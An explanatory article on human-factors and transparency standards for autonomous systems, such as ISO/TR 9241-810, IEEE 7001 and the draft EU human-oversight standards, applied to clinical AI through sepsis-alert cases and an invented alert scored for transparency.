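# Human-factors standards for autonomous systems: transparency, control and trust, and their use in clinical AI

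## What the standards are and the terms they use

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study and design of how people interact with the other parts of a system. Engineers applied it first to cockpits and control rooms and later to office software, and international bodies turned much of what they learned into standards. Some of those bodies now write standards for machines and programs that sense, decide or act partly on their own, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls robotic, intelligent or autonomous (RIA) systems. These standards cover how people should understand such a system, take control of it when they need to, and rely on it to the right degree. These issues are especially important in clinical AI, meaning AI used in patient care, because relying on a system too much or too little can harm a patient.

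### A sepsis alert

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, early 2026) gives his account. The patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids under a protocol that, according to Euronews (2025), called for a large dose immediately. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who had overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise her blood pressure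 without adding fluid.

The hospital would not discuss the case, so the story relies on Hart's account, which leaves open whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right even if the fluids were wrong, because it was the protocol that called for fluids in response.

*Transparency* is honest, relevant information about a system's behaviour, in a form that its recipient can use. Hart needed the flag to indicate whether the software had taken the woman's kidneys into account. An *explanation* is narrower. It is information about why a system produced a particular output or action. A hospital might give its nurses a model's error rates, which is useful transparency but doesn't explain the model's output for a particular patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* repeats how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described that position in 2023: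 "I can't know why. I just have to do it."

Beebe's case also concerns control. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital, however, described the protocol as a recommendation and said that a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

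In the standards, a *control point* is a part of a system's interface through which someone can act on the system. A *transfer of control* is the handover of control points from one controller to another, such as from software to a nurse. A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and *human oversight* is monitoring of an AI system by people who are able to intervene. A designer can give nurses a button that dismisses the alert, but whether a nurse feels free to press it depends on the hospital. At UC Davis, the nurse and her employer disagreed about what the rule was. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that divided control differently. Alerts there went to nurses, who decided whether a physician needed to hear of them and passed on about 55%.

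### Trust, reliance and related terms

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards depending on a system. *Reliance* is the act of accepting or rejecting the system's output. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together, but Beebe relied on an alert that she did not trust. Another nurse might trust a system in general and still reject its output once because a catheter is in plain view.

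A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of what people did. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, sorted them into three groups: those who tended to over-trust AI (26.8%), those who resisted it (32.2%) and those with balanced trust (41.0%). The survey measured how strongly the nurses intended to override alerts but did not observe whether they did, so these figures can't be used to work out a rate of wrong decisions.

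*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The charge nurse's repeated order looks like an instance, but a nurse may follow protocol in an emergency for other reasons, such as a rule, a crowded department or the fear of missing a real case. A single episode is not enough to tell whether automation bias was the cause.

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Hart's reasoning covered all three levels, from the catheter to the failing kidneys to the fluid in the lungs. Designers worry about situation awareness when software does most of the monitoring, because a person who has to step in must first catch up on what is happening.

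*Levels of automation* are scales that describe how work is divided between a person and a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a much-cited one in 1978, with ten steps that range from a person doing everything to a computer acting and ignoring the person. The sepsis flag ranks low on such a scale because it only advises. A protocol that turns the flag into an order moves the whole arrangement up the scale, even if the software stays the same.

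### What clinical AI includes

Decision support software, such as a sepsis alert, gives clinicians a score, warning or recommendation and leaves the action to them. Image-reading software looks for disease on scans and marks suspicious areas or ranks which scans a radiologist should open first. Generative assistants produce text or speech. Some draft consultation notes from recordings, and Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. Scientific American reports that at Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a stenting procedure, a call nurses used to make.

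A closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and changes the dose without anyone confirming each change. Most surgical robots are far less autonomous because the surgeon steers the instruments, while the machine scales and steadies the movements.

Control means something different at each point in this range. For an alert, it means being free to disregard the warning, and for a drafted note, being able to correct the text before it enters the record. For an insulin pump, it includes being able to stop automatic dosing and fall back to a safe state. Switching the pump off may not be safe, because a patient without insulin is also in danger.

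### Who writes the standards

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees draft its standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops standards for electrical and electronic technology, including medical equipment. ISO's subcommittee on the ergonomics of human-system interaction wrote the report on RIA systems, and a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, develops standards on AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also publishes standards.

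In Europe, the standards organisation CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC are responsible for this work. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's members come from industry, society and academia and join through their national bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes how a standard is usually developed. Someone identifies a need, a standards body approves a proposal, and a committee writes a draft. The public comments on the draft, the committee revises it, and the standards body approves and publishes it, then reviews it periodically. The committee works by consensus, which gives the standard its authority but slows the process. When experts are not ready to agree, standards bodies can use other kinds of documents that rank below a standard.

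### Reports, specifications, standards and drafts

ISO describes an International Standard as providing rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A technical specification covers work that is still under development or on which agreement is not yet possible. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects comments and may later turn it into a full standard. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, is a technical specification.

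A technical report provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. It contains no requirements, so a product can neither conform to it nor breach it. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), numbered ISO/TR 9241-810, is a technical report on RIA systems, and its introduction leaves solutions to "future standards". CEN later adopted the report, which gave it a European number but did not make it binding. BSI's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022) is the identical British edition.

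A draft is a text that may become a standard, and European drafts are marked "prEN". The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. Its cover note describes what will follow "if this draft becomes a European Standard". A draft can change a lot before it becomes a standard. CEN-CENELEC's abstract for the second part concerns transparency, while DIN, the German standards body, lists the same standard number under accuracy and robustness.

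The third part, on human oversight, bears most directly on cases like Hart's. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German body's edition of this draft, and was open for comment until 7 October 2026. The full text costs from about €105, but the contents page is free and lists clauses on testing for automation bias, on functions to disregard, override or reverse an output, and on the transition to a safe state. The titles alone do not show what a maker would have to do. Most of the other documents here also have to be bought to see their requirements. ISO, for example, charges 204 Swiss francs for its 51-page report on RIA systems.

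### "Shall", "should" and the force of law

In a standards document, the verb shows whether a statement is binding. The drafting rules in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021 edition) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. "May" gives permission, and "can" describes a possibility. "Must" is only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. One example in the rules is that all fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies.

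If a standard contained the sentence "the interface shall show the cause of each alert", a product without that display could not conform. With "should" in place of "shall", the maker could omit the display and still claim conformity. Either version binds only those who want to claim conformity, because ISO, IEC and IEEE cannot compel anyone to comply.

A hospital can make a standard binding by writing it into a purchase contract, and a court can use one to judge what a careful maker ought to have known. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, warned standards committees that judges and contractual partners might expect a maker to observe even content that is not a requirement. A technical report can therefore carry some weight in a dispute.

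The European Union has a more formal route, in which the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a law. The standard they publish in response is called a *harmonised standard*. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity only once it has been cited. This means the authorities must presume that the product meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Makers can show conformity in another way, but with more work and less certainty. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the method to EU product safety rules, on which lawmakers modelled the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

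The presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. An existing international standard may not fit the Act. For example, the Commission asked for a new text on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, has different aims from the quality management system that the Act requires. A technical report cannot create the presumption, as the abstract of CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a report still in preparation, states explicitly.

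The AI Act's standards are late. In May 2026 the European Commission expected the first of them that year but still had to review them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay as one reason the burden on companies was heavier than lawmakers had expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products such as medical devices. The draft standard on human oversight was open for comment until October 2026 and still had to go through revision, approval and the Commission's review before it could give a presumption of conformity.

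### The main documents

Makers of medical devices already use IEC 62366-1, the standard for usability engineering. Two of its central ideas recur in clinical AI. A *use error* is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. *Summative evaluation* is the final test of whether representative users can use a device's interface safely. IEC TR 60601-4-1 covers medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, and IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgery. IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, ISO 9241-210 covers human-centred design, and ISO/IEC TR 24028 covers the trustworthiness of AI.

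The status column includes a date if one is available from a catalogue, a survey or a comment period. "Published" on its own means that the document came out in the year shown. Anyone planning to claim conformity should check the publisher's catalogue for a later edition.

| Document | Body | Year | Type | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 9241-810 | ISO | 2020 | Technical report | Published; in ISO's catalogue, July 2026 | Design process |
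| ISO 9241-210 | ISO | 2019 | Full standard | Published; in Zhao and Xu's survey, 2025 | Design process |
| IEEE 7001 | IEEE | 2021 | Full standard | Published | Transparency |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | ISO and IEC | 2024 | Technical specification | Published; in Zhao and Xu's survey, 2025 | Control |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | ISO and IEC | 2020 | Technical report | Published; in Zhao and Xu's survey, 2025 | Trust |
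| IEC 62366-1 | IEC | 2015, amended 2020 | Full standard | Published | Design process |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | IEC | 2017 | Technical report | Published | Control |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | IEC | 2019 | Full standard | Published | Control |
| prEN 18229-1 (logging) | CEN-CENELEC | 2026 | Draft | Comment period opened May 2026 | Transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 (human oversight) | CEN-CENELEC | 2026 | Draft | Comment period ended 7 October 2026 | Control |

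## The ergonomics committee's report on autonomous systems

ISO/TR 9241-810 has the widest scope of the documents in the table above. It belongs to ISO 9241, a long series whose early parts dealt with office screens and keyboards. The report covers robots, driverless cars, smart buildings, mood detection and software that tailors adverts to the reader. Its scope does not single out medicine, but is broad enough to include a sepsis alert or an insulin pump.

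The committee chose "breadth not depth, and issues not answers", in the words of ISO's introduction. The report identifies problems that can arise between people and RIA systems, sets priorities for future standards, and leaves the solutions to those standards. A designer can use it to work out what might go wrong with a sepsis alert, but not how the alert should look or behave.

### Why standards for tools were no longer enough

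Earlier parts of the series treat a computer as a tool. A person has a goal, gives a command and sees a result, and the designer tries to make that exchange clear and forgiving. In ISO's report, the committee argued that RIA systems need a different model because they are more connected, are more social, and do not always respond the same way to the same input. The committee wrote that interaction with such an agent "can become a relationship, their interface a personality".

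The committee asks the reader to think about working with a colleague, and then to imagine an RIA system in the colleague's place. Two people working together each have to notice when their cooperation is breaking down, interpret the other's odd behaviour, and have something safe to fall back on. After a few weeks on a ward, a nurse knows which junior doctor tends to over-prescribe, and can ask that doctor why. Software offers few of the cues that people use to learn this about each other.

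Zhao and Xu reach a similar view by comparing errors. When someone types a malformed email address into a web form, a fixed rule rejects it and a message explains what is wrong. A face recognition system may misidentify a person because of poor lighting or skewed training data, and the user may have no way to tell which. A clinician may likewise be unable to tell why a sepsis model made an error.

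The committee's argument fits some clinical AI systems better than others. Sofiya, the agent that phones patients at Mount Sinai, holds conversations, and a patient could easily treat it as a person. A sepsis alert has no personality, and a nurse reads it much like any other monitor. But the alert is still an unusual tool, because it goes off unprompted and the patient, who has the most at stake, never uses it.

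The committee also considered more than levels of automation, which had been central to much of the early work on autonomy. A scale like Sheridan and Verplank's does not account for a hospital's disciplinary rules or for two systems that give conflicting advice.

### How the group worked

The group started from products already in use and projected forwards to more complex and more social ones. ISO lists the group's sources as the futurology literature, regulatory work, reports of current and planned products, and "input from astute observers". The group also considered what users and others in several industries feared or wanted, on topics such as future jobs, safety, rights and culture. The project team then discussed and analysed this material.

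This is a reasonable way to find possible problems, but it can't show how common or harmful each one is, so the report offers expert judgement rather than experimental evidence. It has aged fairly well in one respect, since the committee wrote about interfaces with personalities in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made talking to software common.

The committee chose not to define its main terms. Other standards define "autonomous" and "intelligent" differently to suit their own fields, so the committee used the words in their everyday sense. That avoided a long argument, but a maker cannot use the report to settle whether a product counts as an RIA system. The report is also unclear about its intended readers. One paragraph lists decision-makers, designers and engineers, and the next lists standards developers and ergonomists. The report seems to give the second audience more attention, since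 the longest annex on its contents page, at eleven pages, concerns changes to ergonomics standards.

Jonathan Earthy, who chaired the subcommittee, presents more of the group's thinking in a set of slides, *Evolution of Human Factors standards*. The slides are undated and number the report's clauses differently from the published edition, so they may describe a draft. Earthy plots RIA systems on a chart by scale, from a dialogue that adapts to its user up to AI across a whole society, and by stage of life, from concept to operation. A system's position on the chart determines which problems its users will have.

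The slides also list eight models of the relationship between people and RIA systems. A system can augment a person's abilities, replace a job, let someone work from a distance, join a team, or live in "symbiosis" with people for mutual benefit. It can also influence behaviour, govern people, or act as a parasite that uses them as a source of data. One product can fit several models. A hospital might buy a sepsis model to augment its nurses, then use it to replace some of their work by cutting routine checks that it seems to make unnecessary. If the vendor trains the next version on the nurses' responses, the product also uses them as a source of data. Earthy noted that the list lacked models for relationships with organisations and with society.

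### The six categories of issue

The published report sorts the issues into six categories. It introduces them in about two pages and expands on them in an annex, but only the category titles are free to read. The clinical examples below are illustrations and do not come from ISO.

*Effects on a human* are what a system does to an individual. A radiologist who has read scans with AI for years may become worse at reading them without it, and a nurse who answers false alarms all night may be too tired to notice a real one.

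*Human-RIA system interaction* is the exchange at the screen or device. Adam Hart's uncertainty about what lay behind the sepsis flag belongs here.

*Multiple RIA systems interacting* can harm people even when each system works properly by itself. Suppose a closed-loop pump raises a patient's insulin in response to a high glucose reading, while the hospital's dosing software recommends an extra injection for the same reading. If a nurse follows the recommendation, the patient gets a double correction.

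*Organizational* issues come from the institution around the system. The dispute between Melissa Beebe and UC Davis over the override rule is an example, because the software would have been the same under either version of the rule.

*Social, cultural and ethical* issues include fairness and privacy. A telephone agent might understand one patient's accent poorly and so record their symptoms less accurately than other patients'.

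*Emergent societal* issues appear only when many people or institutions use a technology. If most hospitals in a country bought the same sepsis model, a single fault could affect all of them at once, and few hospitals would be left for comparison.

Unlike the titles, Earthy's slides give a view of what rules on each category would cover and who would make them. The table summarises the slides, not the published report.

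| Category | What the rules would cover | Where the rules would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on a human | Effects on individuals that a system must not have | Regulation on rights and on health and safety at work |
| Human-RIA system interaction | Situations to prevent, acceptable delay, authority to decide or override | A performance standard, possibly mandatory |
| Multiple RIA systems interacting | Degree of transparency, ability to override | Regulation, business practice, engineering standards and contracts |
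| Organizational | Processes, governance, effects on stakeholders, systems that learn | Industry codes and standards of practice, possibly mandatory |
| Social, cultural and ethical | Fairness, trust, offence, safeguarding, privacy | Regulation or convention, possibly religious rulings, probably the law of civil wrongs |
| Emergent societal | Loss of control, accountability | International conventions and regulations |

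On this view, the maker of a sepsis alert could meet a good standard for the alert's interface and still leave most of the issues in the table unaddressed. The hospital, the legislature and the courts would have to deal with those.

### Transparency, override and trust

ISO's report has a one-page clause called "Transparent interaction and transparent users". Only the clause's title is public, but the report's scope gives a good idea of what a transparent user is. The scope includes mood detection and interfaces that adapt to a person's "cognitive or physiological state". In such cases the system and the user each interpret the other. Earthy's slides cover the same subject under physical environments, with notes on wearable technology and on what a system "thinks" the user's state is.

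A hospital system could, for instance, infer from a nurse's typing that the nurse is tired and send urgent alerts to a colleague instead. This might protect patients, but it would also give the hospital a record of the nurse's fatigue. For the system to be transparent, the nurse would need to know how it ranked the alerts, what it had inferred about the nurse, and who could see that inference.

On control, the slides refer in one place to the "authority" to override a system and in another to the "ability" to do so. A nurse with a working override button has the ability, but also needs authority from the hospital. Earthy compares a rule on authority to a requirement for competence, which suggests that the rule would be about the person as much as the machine. The ability to override a system is harder to ensure when systems are connected. For example, a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert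 may not stop the fluid order that the alert has already triggered in another program.

The committee aims to help industry "build appropriate trust", which implies that people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Earthy's slides list what can happen if designers neglect ergonomics, including unsafe "error, delay and violations", failure to gain the expected benefits, and rejection of the system. The slides do not attribute these to over-trust or under-trust, but some fit one better than the other. A nurse who trusts an alert too much may give fluid to a patient who cannot get rid of it. Staff who trust the alert too little may silence it and miss a real case, losing the benefit the hospital paid for. Too much or too little trust can lead to violations, because people skip checks when they trust a system and work around it when they don't.

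The slides list trust among the social, cultural and ethical issues and call for "suitable models" of it. They do not specify an appropriate level of trust or give a measure of reliance.

### The standards that already apply

A clause of the report covers six areas in which ergonomics standards already apply to RIA systems, and the slides name the standards. Three of them matter most for clinical software.

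ISO 9241-110 gives seven principles for interaction. A system should suit the user's task, make clear what it is doing, behave as users expect, be easy to learn, stay under the user's control, cope with use errors, and engage the user. Its contents page lists recommendations on interruption by the user under controllability, and those on trustworthiness under engagement, next to those on motivating people to use the system. Grouping trust with motivation is awkward for clinical AI, because a nurse sometimes does best to ignore the software.

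A larger problem is the standard's scope. It applies to all interactive systems but does not cover the specifics of some fields, such as safety-critical systems, collaborative work and AI features. A sepsis alert arguably belongs to all three. The British edition of ISO's text is current but under review, so the scope may change.

ISO's definition of use error, which excludes system malfunctions, shows the kind of gap that results. Suppose a sepsis model flags a patient who does not have sepsis, and a nurse follows the on-screen instructions and the hospital's protocol. The model has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, since its makers expect some false alarms. Nobody intended the result, but it's hard to say whether it counts as a use error.

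The new edition of ISO 9241-112, published in June 2025, gives six principles for presenting information. Users should be able to detect information, tell one item from another, and interpret each item in only one way. The information should also be concise, consistent and free from distraction. An alert that read "Sepsis risk: 7" would break the interpretation principle if nurses couldn't tell whether 7 was a percentage or a score out of ten.

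These principles would not have solved Hart's problem, however, because the standard does not cover which information a system should present. It could help a designer show clearly that a model had not accounted for kidney disease, but not decide whether to show it.

### A sepsis alert through the design cycle

That decision can come from ISO 9241-210, on human-centred design, which ISO's catalogue lists as reviewed and confirmed. The standard contains both requirements and recommendations. After initial planning, a design team describes the context of use, specifies what users require, produces a design, and evaluates it. The team repeats these four activities until the design meets its users' needs. The details below illustrate how that might go for a sepsis alert.

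The context of use means the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings, including the organisation. The team would watch nurses in a real emergency department. The users would include the charge nurse and the physician as well as the bedside nurse, because ISO counts people who use a system's output as users. The team would also find that an alert sets off a protocol that calls for a large dose of fluid, and that some patients are on dialysis. If the team asked who may depart from the protocol, nurses and managers might give different answers, as at UC Davis. Earthy's slides add that designers should consider people affected by an RIA system who do not use it, which here means the patient.

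The team would use this to write user requirements. One might be that a nurse can tell within ten seconds whether the model took kidney failure into account. Another might be that a nurse can put the fluids on hold while a physician looks at the patient, without cancelling the alert. The second requirement comes from noticing that the alert and the treatment are separate decisions, which a team that had studied only the software would probably have missed.

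The design step turns those requirements into something people can try. An early version could be a paper sketch of an alert that lists the main readings behind the score, marks any missing data, and has a button to hold the fluids and call a physician. The interaction and information principles are most useful at this stage, for example to check that the button is easy to find and that pressing it by mistake does no harm.

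To evaluate the design, the team would put nurses through simulated cases, some with correct alerts and others with false ones. A few should resemble Hart's, where the patient may well have sepsis but the usual treatment is dangerous. The team would record what the nurses did as well as what they thought of the screen. IEC 62366-1 requires makers of medical devices to do a more formal version of this.

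Suppose most of the nurses noticed the kidney warning but gave the fluids anyway. The team would ask them why. If they had misread the warning, the team would redesign it. If they had been afraid of being disciplined, a better screen wouldn't help, and the team would have to go back to the context of use and raise the matter with the hospital. The cycle's main strength is that it can trace a failure to a cause outside the software. Its weakness is that a software company has no power over a hospital's rules.

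An RIA system also complicates the end of the cycle. A conventional program stays the same until someone updates it, but a model may learn from new data, and even a fixed model may perform differently when the patient population changes. ISO 9241-210 already provides for monitoring after release. Earthy's slides call for human-centred design to become "more dynamic" to deal with agents that learn. For the sepsis alert, this could mean repeating the simulated cases each time the vendor retrains the model.

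### The planned successor, ISO 9241-812

The committee is now writing some of the guidance that the 2020 report put off. ISO opened the project in February 2024 under the title "Guidance on 'the ergonomics of' intelligent systems" and gave it to the working group on human-centred design processes. The title later became "Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Systems".

The new document's scope repeats most of the earlier report's list, from robots to adaptive software, but omits the effects of RIA systems on society and government. ISO describes the contents as "practical ergonomics guidelines" for ergonomists and interface designers. The earlier report considered future technology, whereas the new document will cover current technology and refer to existing standards instead of repeating them.

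Its main source is good practice in supervisory command and control, in which an operator monitors a largely automatic process and steps in when needed. The committee is adding material on the topics of the 2020 report, including what is known about interaction with "intelligent" assistants. Supervisory control is a good model for an insulin pump or a bank of intensive-care monitors, but less so for an emergency nurse, who has several patients to look after and can't sit watching the software.

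The document is still a draft. Voting and comments on the committee draft closed on 31 August 2025, and DIN's *Projects of NA 023*, the German ergonomics committee's project list, still listed it at that stage in May 2026. A committee draft circulates among the committee's experts and participating national bodies. ISO's full membership must vote on a later draft before publication.

ISO plans to publish it as an International Standard. Unlike the 2020 report, it could then contain requirements, and a maker might be able to claim conformity to it. But the words "guidance" and "guidelines" suggest that most of it will be recommendations. ISO (2024), a standard on virtual and augmented reality from the same subcommittee, is a close precedent. Its scope uses almost the same wording, "issues and guidance", and it still became an International Standard in April 2024. Publication alone would not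 give a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

### Broad guidance and the problem of testing it

The best argument for broad guidance is that narrow standards can miss the cause of a problem. A standard for alert screens would not have led anyone to examine the fluid protocol in Nevada or the override rule at UC Davis. A team working through the six categories would at least have had to ask about them. Broad categories also last longer. Detailed rules written for the screens of 2020 would be little help to a hospital choosing a generative assistant, but the hospital would still need to ask what happens when two systems disagree. Zhao and Xu name the lack of universal frameworks as one obstacle to standards for human-AI interaction, and a shared list of issues is a first step toward one.

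The objection is that nobody can fail to comply with such guidance. ISO asks readers in its introduction to "take account of the categories of issue and context that do apply". A company might do that with a year of research or a one-page memo, and the report gives a buyer no way to tell which was adequate. "Appropriate trust" has the same defect unless someone specifies what level is appropriate.

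Other documents from the subcommittee partly address this. ISO 9241-110 comes with a checklist for applying its recommendations. iTeh's *ISO/TC 159/SC 4*, a catalogue of the subcommittee's standards, also describes a common format for reporting usability evaluations, which makes it easier for a buyer to see what a maker tested and how. The catalogue also lists a 102-page model for assessing how well an organisation carries out human-centred design. An assessor can use the model to check whether a company actually studies the context of use. But a company with excellent processes can still release an alert that nurses misread, and an assessment of its processes might not reveal that.

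To test the alert itself, someone has to turn a broad issue into a specific measure. "Authority to override" could become the share of nurses who withhold the fluids in a simulated dialysis case, and how long they take to do it. The objection is right about the 2020 report as it stands, but it doesn't show that the issues are untestable. Someone would still have to decide what share is high enough. A standard meant for everything from adverts to driverless cars cannot settle this, because it depends on how much harm the fluids could do and how much a delay would harm patients who need them.

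## Transparency requirements and how a system is scored against them

IEEE 7001 divides transparency into levels that an assessor can check. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and, unusually, offers the PDF free. The standard covers machines such as care robots and what IEEE calls "medical diagnosis (recommender)" systems, so it applies to a sepsis alert even if the software only advises.

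*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the standard but describes a draft of it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites the published edition and summarises its levels for users, which differ in places from the draft's.

### What counts as transparency

The draft defines transparency using the familiar elements of honesty, relevance and a usable form, but is more specific about them. Winfield and colleagues take honesty to exclude deceptive statements as well as false ones, and information is relevant if it bears on the causes of an action, decision or behaviour. The information can come from the system or its designers, so a manual or a record of a design decision can count as well as on-screen information.

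Some standards define transparency differently. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, quotes an ISO and IEC report on software testing that defines it as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A sepsis model would do well under that definition if its vendor published the full code. Under IEEE's definition, the code might make the model transparent to an engineer but not to a nurse.

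IEEE also uses "explainability" more broadly than some readers will expect. In the draft, it means how accessible a system's internal state and decision-making are to non-experts, so a general guide to the model contributes to explainability. An explanation of a particular alert appears only at level 3 of the scale for users.

### Five groups and their levels

The standard divides the people who need information into five groups. Users need to understand what the system is doing and why. The wider public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system. Incident investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and judge how the company runs itself.

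Nurses and physicians are the users of a sepsis alert. The patient fits best among the bystanders, on a scale that also serves passers-by.

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time already had or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some required methods that were still being researched in 2021. An assessor checks only whether the maker can demonstrate that a feature is present, not how good the feature is.

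These are the levels for users. The draft column comes from Winfield and colleagues, who printed an abridged version for robots, so some of the differences may come from the abridgement.

| Level | Draft, for robots (2021) | Published edition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant |
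| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The level 1 information in interactive form |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

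The clearest change is at level 5. The reference to data at level 1 also matters for clinical AI, because it means a nurse's manual should describe the patients whose records trained the model.

The scale for accident investigators, again in the draft's version for robots, is mostly about recording.

| Level | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
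| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

Winikoff and colleagues confirm that the published edition requires an event data recorder for investigators, like an aircraft's black box. The wording of individual levels may have changed since the draft, so anyone scoring a real product should use the published text, which IEEE provides for free.

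The difference between levels 2 and 4 has already mattered in investigations of driverless cars. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why. Level 3 poses a more practical problem, because robots in general had no standard log format to conform to when Winfield and colleagues wrote. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard for social robots, but the maker of a sepsis alert would need a format suited to hospital software.

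Investigators' levels build on each other, so a product at level 4 has everything in levels 1 to 3, and its score is a single number. Users' scores are lists of levels because a designer may meet one level without meeting those below it, for example by supplying the interactive guide of level 2 in place of the manual.

### What it takes to comply

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. The maker of a sepsis alert could therefore meet the standard just by providing a decent manual.

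Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for compliance is low. They write that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and that the proper statement gives the result for every group. They defend the low threshold because needs vary. Level 1 for one group might be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use, whereas a safety-critical system should generally score higher. They recommend that the maker choose the levels through an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for the physical, psychological and social harms a product could cause. The British standard BS 8611 gives a method for assessing robots in this way.

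A hospital buying software learns almost nothing from the claim that a product "complies with IEEE 7001" without the scores. It can usefully ask the vendor which transparency level the product reaches for each stakeholder group and what evidence supports that level.

### Assessing a product and specifying a new one

One of the draft's two procedures, the System Transparency Assessment, scores a system that already exists. For each of the five groups, the assessor finds the highest level that the product demonstrably reaches and records the evidence. For users, the assessor does this for each separate level reached, not just the highest.

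Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. Its makers give parents a manual and an interactive guide, so it meets levels 1 and 2 for users. It announces that it is a robot when it wakes, which meets level 1 for the public. It reaches level 2 for each of the three expert groups, partly because the designers added a data logger after an ethical risk assessment, without which investigators would have had almost no evidence.

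The maker of a planned product writes a System Transparency Specification to set out which transparency levels the product should reach and why. These decisions become design requirements. In the worked example, an invented company called nextVac is designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It first visits healthcare sites and talks to staff, managers and cleaning contractors. It then specifies levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It plans to repeat the specification and the risk assessment until they are consistent.

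nextVac also gives reasons for stopping where it does. Its cleaner has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds, so the company sees no need for it to answer questions. Nor does it learn, which is one reason the log need not record why it made each decision. A buyer can check this kind of reasoning, and it would fail for a sepsis alert built on a complex model, where the reason for an output is often what the nurse most needs.

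### Scoring an invented sepsis alert

Suppose a company sells hospitals a sepsis alert. Every fifteen minutes the software reads each patient's vital signs and blood results, calculates a risk score out of 100 and flags anyone above 60. The flag shows the score and a label saying it came from software. The manual explains how the model works, describes the patients in its training data and gives its error rates. An online tutorial takes nurses through invented cases and lets them watch the score change.

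The company gives regulators a description of the system and a validation report. Its software keeps a time-stamped log, in the company's own format, of the readings it received, the alerts it issued and the buttons nurses pressed. An investigator can replay a patient's data as the software received it. The company has ISO 9001 certification for quality management and has done an ethical risk assessment, but it has no ongoing process for overseeing ethical questions.

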